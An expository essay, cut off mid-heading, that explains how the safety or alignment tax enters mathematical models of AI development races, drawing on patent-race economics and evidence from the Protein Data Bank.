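# How safety investment enters the performance function in AI race models

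## What a model of an AI race contains

A model of an AI race is a small mathematical game in which several developers compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. Each developer also decides how much care to take, and less care means a higher chance that the finished system causes a disaster. Researchers use such models partly because data about the race itself is hard to get, as *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) points out. Verbal arguments also support opposite conclusions, since rivalry may push developers to cut corners but a shared interest in avoiding disaster may hold them back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented the first formal model of the problem.

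Every such game needs an assumption about what a developer gives up by making a system safe instead of building the unsafe version. This loss of performance, money or time is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. Without it, every team would choose as much safety as possible, and there would be nothing to model. Modellers write the tax into their equations in quite different ways, and it isn't obvious whether its form and size change the level of safety that a model predicts or only its scale.

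### Teams, capability and safety

The players are n teams, which may stand for firms, laboratories or states. Two is the most common choice for n. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by arguing that very few countries have the computing infrastructure and talent to compete.

Each team has a capability c, meaning how good it is at building AI before it takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues assign capability at random. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) treats it as something a state already has, such as its GDP or military budget. In other models, teams buy it or build it up over time.

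The team then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Usually s is the probability that the winner's system causes no disaster, so a winner with s = 0.7 runs a 30 percent risk of disaster. Some modellers allow only two options. Roussel and colleagues, for example, let a state pause (s = 1) or race (s = 0.85), and they base the 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers.

A performance function turns capability, resources and safety choices into a team's strength in the race, p. This is where the tax enters. Two simple versions are

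p = c − τs  and  p = c(1 − τs),

where τ (tau) is the tax size. In the first version τ is the amount of capability lost at full safety, and every team with the same s loses the same amount: an additive drag. In the second, τ is the fraction lost, and every team with the same s loses the same percentage: a proportional drag. An additive τ of 0.4 means little by itself. It is a heavy tax if the best and worst teams differ by 0.5 in capability and a trivial one if they differ by 50, so the size of a tax only makes sense against the range or level of capability in the race.

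### From performance to a chance of winning

The strongest team need not win, because research involves luck. A contest success function turns all the teams' performances into each team's probability of winning, q. The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two standard kinds. For two teams, the ratio form is

q₁ = p₁ᵐ / (p₁ᵐ + p₂ᵐ)

and the difference form, also called logistic, is

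q₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[m(p₂ − p₁)]),

where exp[x] means 2.718 to the power x. The parameter m is decisiveness: how strongly a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning.

Suppose one team has performance 6 and the other 4. Under the ratio form with m = 1, the stronger team wins with probability 6/10, or 60 percent. Under the difference form with m = 0.5, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp[−1]), or 73 percent. The gap between 60 and 73 is not interesting, since a different m would close it. What happens when both teams pay a tax is more telling:

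| Performance of the two teams | Ratio form, m = 1 | Difference form, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 (no tax) | 60% | 73% |
| 4 and 2 (each loses 2) | 67% | 73% |
| 3 and 2 (each loses half) | 60% | 62% |

Under the difference form, subtracting the same amount from each team's performance leaves the odds unchanged, while cutting each team's performance by the same percentage helps the weaker team. Under the ratio form, the equal subtraction helps the leader and the equal percentage cut has no effect. *Contest functions*, a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), traces the two forms to different kinds of luck. The difference form follows if luck adds a random amount, drawn from a particular distribution, to each contestant's effort. The ratio form follows if luck multiplies effort.

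The ratio form of the contest is the difference form applied to the logarithm of performance. If performance is c(1 − τs), its logarithm is log c + log(1 − τs). A proportional drag in a ratio contest is therefore equivalent to a subtracted tax in a difference contest with capability on a logarithmic scale, though the subtracted amount grows faster than s does. The effect of the tax thus depends on the form of the contest as well as the form of the tax.

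Hirshleifer was interested in what happens to a side that makes no effort. Under the ratio form, it loses everything, however little the opponent commits. Under the difference form, it keeps some chance of winning. With m = 0.5, for example, a team with performance 0 still beats a team with performance 4 about 12 percent of the time. The ratio form also breaks down if performance is negative, which can easily happen when performance is c − τs.

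As m falls towards zero, both forms become a lottery that ignores performance. As m grows without limit, the best performer becomes certain to win, which is what Armstrong and colleagues assume. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low m with technologies that nobody yet knows how to build, and high m with new versions of existing ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a moderate value in a difference-form contest on arrival dates. In its calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which raises its chance of the prize from one third to 55 percent against two otherwise equal rivals.

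### What the teams want

The prize for winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the system, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the example that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives, e = 0.4 means that a firm regards another firm's win as 40 percent as bad as disaster. With two teams, and with the winner's safety deciding the outcome, the expected payoff of team 1 is

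q₁s₁ + (1 − e)q₂s₂.

Cutting s₁ raises q₁ but makes each win worth less. All the tension in these models comes from that trade.

Some papers use other scales. Roussel and colleagues write W for the loss from a rival's safe win and C, which may exceed the value of winning, for the loss from catastrophe. This extends earlier models less than Roussel and colleagues suggest, because only the relative distances between the three outcomes matter to a team that maximises expected utility. A state whose utility from catastrophe is −C has the same preferences as a team with enmity e = W/(1 + C), so raising C has the same effect as lowering W. With W = 1 and C = 3, e is 0.25.

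To predict behaviour, modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend gains by leaving alone. So a game can have several equilibria, and one can be worse for some players than another.

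### Why a close rival lowers safety

A team with capability 1 and no rivals wins whatever it does. Its payoff is s, so it has no reason to accept any risk and chooses s = 1.

The leader now faces a follower with capability 0.8. Performance is c − s (a tax size of 1), the better performer always wins, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader stays at full safety, its performance is 0, and the follower can beat that with a safety level just under 0.8. The follower does so because winning gives it a payoff of nearly 0.8, while a safe win by the leader would give it only 0.5. The leader can respond by cutting its own safety slightly, since at equal performance it always has 0.2 more safety than the follower, but then the follower cuts again.

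The process stops when the leader reaches s = 0.4. The follower would then have to drop below 0.2 to overtake, which would give it a payoff of less than 0.2, while it expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from letting the leader win. The leader wins, as it would have anyway, but with a 60 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it could have stayed at full safety throughout.

Armstrong and colleagues show that when the tax is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. For a tax of size τ, the formula becomes lead/(τe), with the same maximum. Halving the tax in the example doubles the leader's safety to 0.8, while halving both the tax and the lead leaves it unchanged. In this very simple race, the effect of the tax on safety therefore depends on its size relative to the lead.

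### What safety is paid in

In the example, the safe version of a system is less capable and therefore less competitive. Roussel and colleagues describe safety as a tax on capability because checks and staged deployment slow progress.

In other models, safety and performance draw on the same budget. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each team buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In these models, a richer team can afford more of both. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single team pushes the probability of a safe outcome towards 1, because the team can spend less of its budget on staying ahead.

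Safety can also slow a team down. In the model of Han and colleagues, a team that skips precautions works v times as fast, so at v = 1.5 it finishes 100 rounds of work in the time a safe team finishes 67. Safe teams also bear a running cost. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms cannot buy safety. A safety threshold rises at its own steady pace, and a firm stays safe only by slowing down or pausing until the threshold catches up. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), safety knowledge likewise grows at a fixed rate that neither player controls.

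Models that include time often represent danger as a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The risk accumulates, so Gan calculates that a hazard rate of 1 percent a month makes a disaster about 11 percent likely within a year.

The models differ in two further respects, whose safety choice determines the disaster and who suffers from it:

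| Model | Safety paid in | Whose choice determines the disaster | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | capability | the winner's | all teams |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | capability | the winner's; both teams' in an extension | all teams |
| Roussel and colleagues | capability | the winner's | all teams |
| Jensen and colleagues | budget | everyone's, or the winner's | all teams |
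| Han and colleagues | time and running cost | each unsafe team's own | that team; others too in an extension |
| Fudenberg and Koh | time | that of the firm furthest ahead | all teams |
| Gan | time | everyone's, added up | all teams |

### Whose safety counts, and who is harmed

Suppose two teams have equal chances of winning and safety levels of 0.9 and 0.6. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, the probability of avoiding one is 0.75, the average of the two levels. If each team can cause a disaster independently, the probability is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the outcome depends only on the less safe team, it is 0.6. The same safety levels therefore give a disaster risk of 25, 46 or 40 percent, before accounting for any change in the teams' behavior.

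Emery-Xu and colleagues let the risk of disaster depend on the loser's safety as well as the winner's, as it would if both teams ran dangerous tests during the race. In the version where no team knows anyone's capability, equal weighting leads teams to halve their equilibrium safety at full enmity, provided they were below full safety to begin with. Each team still bears the full performance penalty of its own precautions, but those precautions now contribute only half as much to making its own victory safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the safety threshold, so a follower adds no danger until it takes the lead.

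In most of these models a disaster ruins everyone, so even rivals share an interest in avoiding one. The shared loss also creates what Gan calls a hazard externality, in which a lab that speeds up endangers every lab's stake but weighs only the danger to its own. Han and colleagues instead treat disaster as a personal setback, in which the unsafe team loses what it has earned and a careful rival loses nothing. Their conclusions stayed the same when they spread the setback across the participants, equally or unequally. However, their teams choose only between safe and unsafe conduct, so the result may not carry over to models in which a team can reduce its safety level gradually.

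## Speed against quality in patent races and product development, 1967 to 2025

Economists modelled races between firms decades before anyone modelled a race to build AI, and many components of AI race models come from that work. In the oldest economic models, a firm spends more money to go faster. In later ones, it accepts a lower-quality finished product, a trade-off much closer to the one facing an AI developer whose safety work slows it down.

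### Paying for time

Scherer (1967), in *Research and Development Resource Allocation Under Rivalry*, studied how competition affects the speed of innovation. He started from a tradeoff between time and cost that he and M. J. Peck had described in a book on American weapons programmes. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, lists three ways to finish a project sooner. A firm can assign more people, with diminishing returns; try several approaches at once, in case some fail; or start each test before the last has yielded all its information. Only the third resembles skimping on safety, because the firm saves time by proceeding with less information.

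Scherer illustrates the tradeoff with an example by the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
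| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |

Each month saved costs more going down the table, from about $0.5 million to $0.65 million and then $2.2 million. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, also found that expected cost rises at an increasing rate as expected time falls, under a variety of assumptions. But General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Nelson's example gives him some support, since building two prototypes at once is both cheaper and faster than committing to a single one, which costs $90 million and takes 58 months.

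If C(T) is the cost of finishing at date T, b(t) the benefit per month at date t, r the discount rate and H the end of the planning period, the firm chooses T to maximise

∫ b(t)e^(−rt) dt − C(T), with the integral running from T to H.

A developer should keep spending to finish sooner until saving another month costs more than a month of benefits is worth. If those benefits are worth $1 million a month, the fighter programme should build three prototypes at once. A rival makes delay more expensive, because a firm that comes second may also lose sales in every later month. To study this effect, Scherer simplified the cost side by assuming that each firm knows exactly how much it will cost to finish by a given date.

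### Races without memory

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) treats the finishing date as random. A firm's spending determines its arrival rate h, which is the hazard rate for making the discovery. The first firm to succeed wins a prize V, and the others get nothing.

Let a be the sum of the rivals' arrival rates. The probability that firm 1 has found nothing by time t is exp[−h₁t], and the probability that no rival has is exp[−at]. Firm 1 therefore wins in a short interval dt around t with probability h₁ exp[−(h₁ + a)t] dt. Adding this up over all future times gives

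q₁ = ∫ h₁ exp[−(h₁ + a)t] dt = h₁ / (h₁ + a).

A firm's chance of winning is its own arrival rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates. This is the ratio form of the contest with m = 1 and the arrival rate as performance. If safety cuts every firm's rate by the same percentage, they all arrive later but their chances of winning stay the same.

Doraszelski (2003) points out that, under a constant rate, the knowledge firms have gathered through past research has no bearing on their current efforts. A firm with ten years of work behind it is no more likely to succeed next month than a newcomer that spends the same amount, so no firm can be ahead.

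Whether rivalry raises spending depends on when the firm pays. In Loury's model it pays everything at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, let it pay x per year until somebody wins, which gives it an expected payoff of

Π = (hV − x) / (r + h + a).

Here hV − x is the expected gain per year of racing, and the denominator accounts for discounting and for the chance that the race ends. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

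h′(V − Π) = 1,

where h′ is the extra arrival rate that one more unit of spending buys. A discovery brings the firm V, but it also ends a race that was already worth Π to it, so the net gain is V − Π. When rivals speed up, Π falls. The firm then has less to lose by ending the race early and more to gain by winning it, so it spends more.

With Loury's payment at the start, the payoff is hV/(r + h + a) − x. Faster rivals still make delay more dangerous, but they also make it less likely that the money will earn anything back. The second effect prevails once r + a exceeds h, as it always does between equal firms. Lee and Wilde found that two of Loury's conclusions depend on how he specifies costs. The difference is easy to see with a prize of 8, a discount rate of 10 percent a year, and a cost of h² for an arrival rate of h:

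| Number of firms | Rate per firm, paying yearly | Rate per firm, paying at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.21 | 0.93 |

When firms pay yearly, each of two competitors spends about 11 times as much per year as a firm on its own. If they pay at the start instead, the first two firms spend less when a third enters. Either way, adding firms raises their combined rate of discovery, so the discovery comes sooner.

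### When the laggard gives up

Firms in a real race learn from their past work. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models this by letting a firm's chance of discovery grow with its experience. It also assumes that the prize is large enough to cover one firm's research, but not the research of two firms that both continue to the end. Under these assumptions, if one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other never competes, although its chance of winning would have been almost as good.

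The argument works backwards from the level of experience at which a firm expects to cover its remaining costs even if its rival stays in the race. If both firms keep going, the leader reaches that level first and then stays in whatever the follower does. The follower still expects a loss at that point, so it quits. Because it can foresee this from the start, it has no reason to spend anything in the meantime.

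This reasoning fails if the follower has a way to overtake. For instance, the follower may get lucky with a preliminary discovery it has to make first, or the leader may learn of the follower's moves only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues model the delay with a race of a fixed number of steps, in which each firm sees what its rival did last period but not what it is doing now.

Suppose the prize is 20 and the invention needs four steps. In each period, a firm can take one step at a cost of 1 or two steps at a cost of 3. A firm on its own takes one step per period and earns 16. Two firms that start level both take two steps per period, finish in two periods and expect 20/2 − 6 = 4 each. Together they earn 8, half as much as the firm on its own, and the invention arrives in half the time. If one firm has three steps left and the other has four, the leader takes two steps with probability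 4/7 and the follower gives up with probability 8/9. If the follower is two or more steps behind, it always gives up and the leader returns to one step per period. When firms learn of each other's progress sooner, followers give up at smaller gaps, and with short enough delays any lead decides the race.

Harris and Vickers (1987) studied races with many stages and concluded that the leader invests more than the follower. Under other assumptions, economists have found that the follower invests more and the lead changes hands. Who invests more seems to depend on details such as how effort translates into progress.

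The comparison with AI is closest for large leads. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is far enough ahead can adopt full safety, much as the leader in a patent race can slow down. But while the follower in a patent race quits because research costs money, the follower in the AI race could still win by cutting its safety far enough. It declines because it values a win at that level of risk less than a safe win by the leader.

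### A better product or an earlier one

In the models described so far, the invention's quality does not depend on when it arrives. In *New Product Development*, Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996) let a firm trade off product performance against time to market. They had in mind industries such as software and consumer electronics, where a product can be sold for only a limited time before it becomes obsolete.

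Let g be the speed at which the developers improve the product, t the launch date and T the date at which the market closes. At launch the product has performance Q = gt. If the competing product has performance K, the firm's market share is

Q / (Q + K).

Cohen and colleagues reach this ratio by applying a difference-form choice rule, standard in marketing, to the logarithm of performance. Leaving out wages and any older product that the firm already sells, its profit is proportional to

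(T − t) × gt / (gt + K).

Waiting raises the market share but leaves less time to sell. The best launch date is

t* = [√(K(K + gT)) − K] / g.

The table starts from an example that Cohen and colleagues use (g = 0.2, K = 1 and T = 10 years) and changes one number at a time:

| Case | Launch after | Performance at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 3.7 years | 0.73 |
| Market closes after 5 years | 2.1 years | 0.41 |
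| Improvement is twice as fast | 3.1 years | 1.24 |
| Competing product is four times as good | 4.5 years | 0.90 |

Halving the time available shortens development by 43 percent. Doubling the speed of improvement brings the launch forward by only about seven months, because the firm uses most of the extra speed to make a better product. Cohen and colleagues show that, in the full model, faster improvement always leads to a better product and sometimes to a later launch.

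The last row may be surprising, since stronger competition makes the firm take longer. No firm wins the whole market, so a firm that arrives a year late loses a year of sales, while one that arrives with a poor product loses sales for as long as the product is on the market. The effect has a limit once the firm also has to pay wages, and Cohen and colleagues find that the firm should then attempt the largest improvement when its competitor is of intermediate strength. However, their model fixes the competitor's performance, so it describes one firm's decision and not a race in which competitors react to each other.

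Cohen and colleagues show that a poorly chosen target can cause a rushed launch. Hewlett-Packard tried to halve the time its products took to break even, but they prove that a firm that minimises this time launches too early to maximise its profit. As an example of what can go wrong, they give a General Electric refrigerator with a new type of compressor that failed in use. The company had to recall more than a million of them.

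### Rushed work in structural biology

The best evidence that racing lowers quality comes from science. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models a race to publish in which a scientist first decides how much to invest in starting a project. If the start succeeds, the scientist decides how long to work on it without knowing whether a rival exists or when that rival began. Working longer raises quality. Whoever publishes first gets more credit, though the runner-up may get some too.

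The scientist should publish when the percentage gain in quality from another month's work falls below the discount rate plus the percentage of expected credit lost by waiting that month. Suppose a rival is certain to exist, is equally likely to have started at any time within a year of the scientist, and would take half the credit by publishing first. In an even race, a month's delay then reduces expected credit by 2.8 percent. If the probability that the rival exists is one half, the reduction is 1.2 percent. A scientist without rivals should wait until the gain in quality falls to the discount rate.

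Hill and Stein predict that scientists will rush the most important projects and do them worst, because those projects attract more competitors. They tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. The archive is unusually well suited to the test because it scores each structure on how detailed the experimental data are and how well the proposed model fits them. It computes or checks these scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three of the scores into one index.

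Their main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. To measure importance, they predicted how often other researchers would cite a structure, using only facts available before the work began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They measured working time from the collection of the X-ray data to the deposit of the structure. They counted a race whenever a second team had deposited the same structure before the first team's became public.

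Hill and Stein then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The important structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of about 6 percent. They were finished more than two months sooner and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Adjusting for molecule size made little difference. When Hill and Stein compared only projects from the same principal investigator, the quality gap was still about half a standard deviation, but the difference in working time was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for haste is therefore weaker than the evidence for lower quality, perhaps partly because the archive doesn't record the time spent growing crystals, which is often the slowest step.

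Hill and Stein test whether important proteins are simply harder to work on by comparing structural genomics programmes with other scientists. The programmes receive US federal funding to map a wide variety of proteins, and their researchers care less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in a journal, against more than 80 percent for other scientists. Quality falls more steeply with importance among the other scientists, who compete to publish, than in the programmes. If difficulty were the whole explanation, it would fall just as steeply in both groups.

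Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a hypothetical project appeared. Respondents who believed their project was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. These are stated intentions, but random assignment rules out the objection about difficulty. Together with the comparison group, the experiment provides fairly strong evidence that competition itself lowers quality.

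Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. This usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

### A disaster that the loser shares

A scientist deciding when to publish faces much the same choice as an AI developer deciding how safe to make its system. Each can improve its chance of coming first by accepting lower quality or less safety. If the winner takes everything and quality stands in for safety, the scientist's expected payoff, ignoring discounting, is q₁s₁. The expected payoff in an AI race is q₁s₁ + (1 − e)q₂s₂, which reduces to q₁s₁ at full enmity (e = 1).

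When enmity is less than full, an AI developer also benefits if its rival wins, and benefits more the safer the rival is. If enmity (e) is 0.5 and the rival's safety level is 0.7, a team that lets the rival win still has an expected payoff of 0.35. This gives the team a reason to hold back that patent racers lack, because a firm that leaves a patent race saves only its remaining costs, regardless of the quality of the winner's invention.

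But a team that leaves the race still faces a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone, and no later team can fix the damage the way biologists fixed poor protein structures. The patent-race models contain no such event, so AI models that keep the random arrival times have to add it separately, usually as a disaster with its own hazard rate.

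## Safety subtracted from capability, 2013 to 2016

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues described in a 2013 technical report and in *AI & Society* in 2016, each team chooses its safety level once, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Unlike the patent-race models, this model does not represent time.

### The rules and the size of the tax

Each of n teams draws its capability c at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s and scores c − s, and the highest score wins. As usual, a team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

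μ determines how much capability matters compared with caution. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, whatever the value of μ. Two random teams differ in capability by μ/3 on average, so the extra point matters little at μ = 30, but at μ = 0.3 it guarantees victory over a fully careful rival.

Dividing every score by μ leaves the ranking unchanged. Capability then becomes x = c/μ, which runs from 0 to 1, and performance becomes

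p = x − s/μ.

This is an additive drag with a tax size of τ = 1/μ. At μ = 2, for example, full safety lowers a team's performance by half the capability gap between the worst and best possible teams. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk always falls as μ rises, so a smaller tax makes the race safer. They doubt that anyone can do much about μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks.

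### When no team knows any capabilities

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers at the time were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would achieve it.

All teams are then in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its performance rises by τε. Its chance of winning also rises by τε, whatever the number of teams. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains τε × es. The price is that its system is less likely to work in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

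s = 1/(τen),

up to a maximum of 1. Teams therefore choose full safety exactly when the tax is at most 1/(en). For two teams at full enmity the threshold is 0.5, and for five it is 0.2. Halving enmity doubles both numbers.

Above the threshold, each team gives up τs = 1/(en) of performance for safety, no matter how large the tax τ is. If the tax halves, teams choose twice as much safety and go no faster.

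### When each team knows its own capability

When each team knows its own x but not anyone else's, stronger teams still end up with higher performance. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, a stronger team that expected to do worse could discard some of its capability. A team with capability x therefore wins when all its rivals have capability below x, which has probability xⁿ⁻¹.

Because stronger teams also choose more safety, the teams' performances lie closer together than their capabilities. Let s′ be the rise in safety per unit of capability. A team that cuts safety by ε overtakes rivals up to τε/(1 − τs′) above it in capability, which raises its chance of winning by (n − 1)xⁿ⁻² times that distance. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

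τes(n − 1) = x(1 − τs′),

and the solution is

s = x/(τk), where k = 1 + e(n − 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Safety is proportional to capability, so the weakest teams take almost no precautions.

### When everyone knows everything

If all capabilities are public, only the lead Δ (delta) of the best team over the next best matters. As in the earlier example of a leader and a close follower, the leader is secure once the safety level at which the follower draws level, s − Δ/τ, is no higher than (1 − e)s, the follower's payoff from losing. That gives the formula already stated,

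s = Δ/(τe),

up to a maximum of 1. In this equilibrium the follower's own safety is 1 − e times the leader's, as Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate.

The rules also allow less safe equilibria. In that example, with a tax of 1, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety was 0.4. But if the follower takes no precautions, the leader's best choice is a safety of 0.2, and the follower has no reason to change. Armstrong and colleagues choose the safest of these equilibria, which is where two teams would stop if they started from full safety and cut it a little at a time. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly support this choice. When they add luck to the race, they find a single equilibrium, which approaches the same formula as the luck disappears.

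### The chance of disaster

The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might draw:

| What teams know | Disaster probability, heavy tax | Disaster probability, light tax |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 1/(τen), if τ > 1/(en) | 0 |
| Own capability | 1 − n/[(n + 1)τk], if τ > 1/k | (τk)ⁿ/(n + 1) |
| All capabilities | 1 − 1/[(n + 1)τe], if τ > 1/e | 1 − [1 − (1 − τe)ⁿ⁺¹]/[(n + 1)τe] |

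The heavy-tax formulas are easy to check because the best of n random teams has an average capability of n/(n + 1) and an average lead of 1/(n + 1). In the original notation, the entry for own capability is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], where n multiplies μ and is not an exponent.

For two teams at full enmity, the formulas give these probabilities:

| Tax size τ | μ | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
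|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

If teams know nothing, the danger disappears when the tax is below a certain threshold, but if they know something, any positive tax leaves some risk. This makes the threshold less useful for policy, because Emery-Xu and colleagues regard complete ignorance as a lower bound on what real states know.

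In all three cases the teams run a risk of disaster, but the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions.

### Why information usually adds danger

At a tax of 1, two enemy teams that don't know either team's capability both choose a safety level of 0.5. If each learns its own capability, a team at the very top of the capability range still chooses 0.5, and any other team chooses less. For any number of teams and any enmity up to 1, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses no more safety than it would without knowing its capability, so private knowledge never lowers the risk.

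Under public knowledge, a leader takes risks when its closest rival is near it in capability, however capable both of them are. Under private knowledge, a winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes rare as the tax shrinks. With two teams and a small tax, halving the tax cuts the risk to a quarter under private knowledge but only to about half under public knowledge.

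Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", but they note that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when μ and enmity are both low. The formulas give a somewhat stronger result, that public knowledge is safer at any enmity below 1 if the tax is above 1/e. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is safer whenever the tax is above 0.6. At a tax of 1, the risk is 42 percent with public knowledge and 56 percent with private knowledge.

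The reversal is most striking when enmity is low. At an enmity of 0.1 and a tax of 1, two teams that know both capabilities run a 10 percent risk, while two that know only their own run a 39 percent risk. The weakest teams have so little chance of winning that taking precautions gains them almost nothing. Slightly stronger teams then cut their own safety, partly to avoid losing to a more reckless team, and still stronger teams do the same. When capabilities are public, a leader can see that it has no reckless rival close behind.

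Emery-Xu and colleagues look for the same patterns in history. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so the United States had raced harder while wrongly believing it was behind. In the space race, the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and it launched its own satellite about four months later. Both episodes fit the model's account of who hurries, but they are weak evidence about safety, because there is no measure of how many precautions the governments dropped, and a state may speed up by spending more instead.

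Other assumptions can give the opposite result. Gan reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race towards a rising safety threshold, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a safe pace.

### When more teams help

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning and less to lose by taking risks. Under public knowledge, a crowded field also leaves the leader with a smaller lead. The effect of going from two teams to five, at an enmity of 0.5, depends on the tax:

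| What teams know | τ = 0.5, two teams | τ = 0.5, five teams | τ = 0.2, two teams | τ = 0.2, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 19% | 44% | 3% | 1% |
| All capabilities | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

When each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two if the tax is below about 0.26. This is because only weak teams take risks when the tax is low, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

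By Armstrong and colleagues' own formula for private knowledge, a third team lowers the risk if enmity is below 1/7, even under a heavy tax. Their claim that at low μ more teams "will certainly worsen the situation" therefore isn't quite true. The reduction is small, however. At an enmity of 0.1 and a tax of 1, the risk falls from 39 to 38 percent.

"Racing to the Precipice" recommends encouraging groups to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in special circumstances, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

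### If safety costs some teams less

In the model, a unit of safety reduces every team's performance by the same amount. This assumption matters because a leader's level of safety depends on how much performance its rival loses per unit of safety, as well as on how much the leader loses.

Let the leader's tax be τ₁ and the follower's τ₂. The follower can now draw level by choosing a safety level of (τ₁s − Δ)/τ₂. Setting this equal to (1 − e)s, its payoff from losing, gives the leader's safety:

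s = Δ/[τ₁ − (1 − e)τ₂].

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a 20 percent cut in the tax has very different effects depending on who gets it:

| Leader's tax | Follower's tax | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

If safety reduces the follower's performance by less than before, and nothing changes for the leader, the leader becomes less safe. The follower can now overtake without giving up as much safety, so it finds overtaking more attractive, and the leader has to give up some of its own safety to stay ahead.

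This complicates the case for sharing safety techniques. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged that openness about safety measures was plausibly good, but that openness about source code and science could tighten the race until the winner could not take any precaution that slowed it down. In the model, sharing science also tightens the race, because it shrinks the lead. Publishing a safety technique that nobody had before helps, moving the leader from 0.40 to 0.50. But if a leader already has the technique and passes it on to its follower, the leader drops from 0.67 to 0.50. Bostrom's judgement may still be right, because this result depends on the lead being public and on the follower's own system never causing harm.

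The performance lost to safety could also grow with capability, for example in proportion to it. Leaders would then lose more performance than followers for the same level of safety, which the subtractive model rules out.

### If the best score doesn't always win

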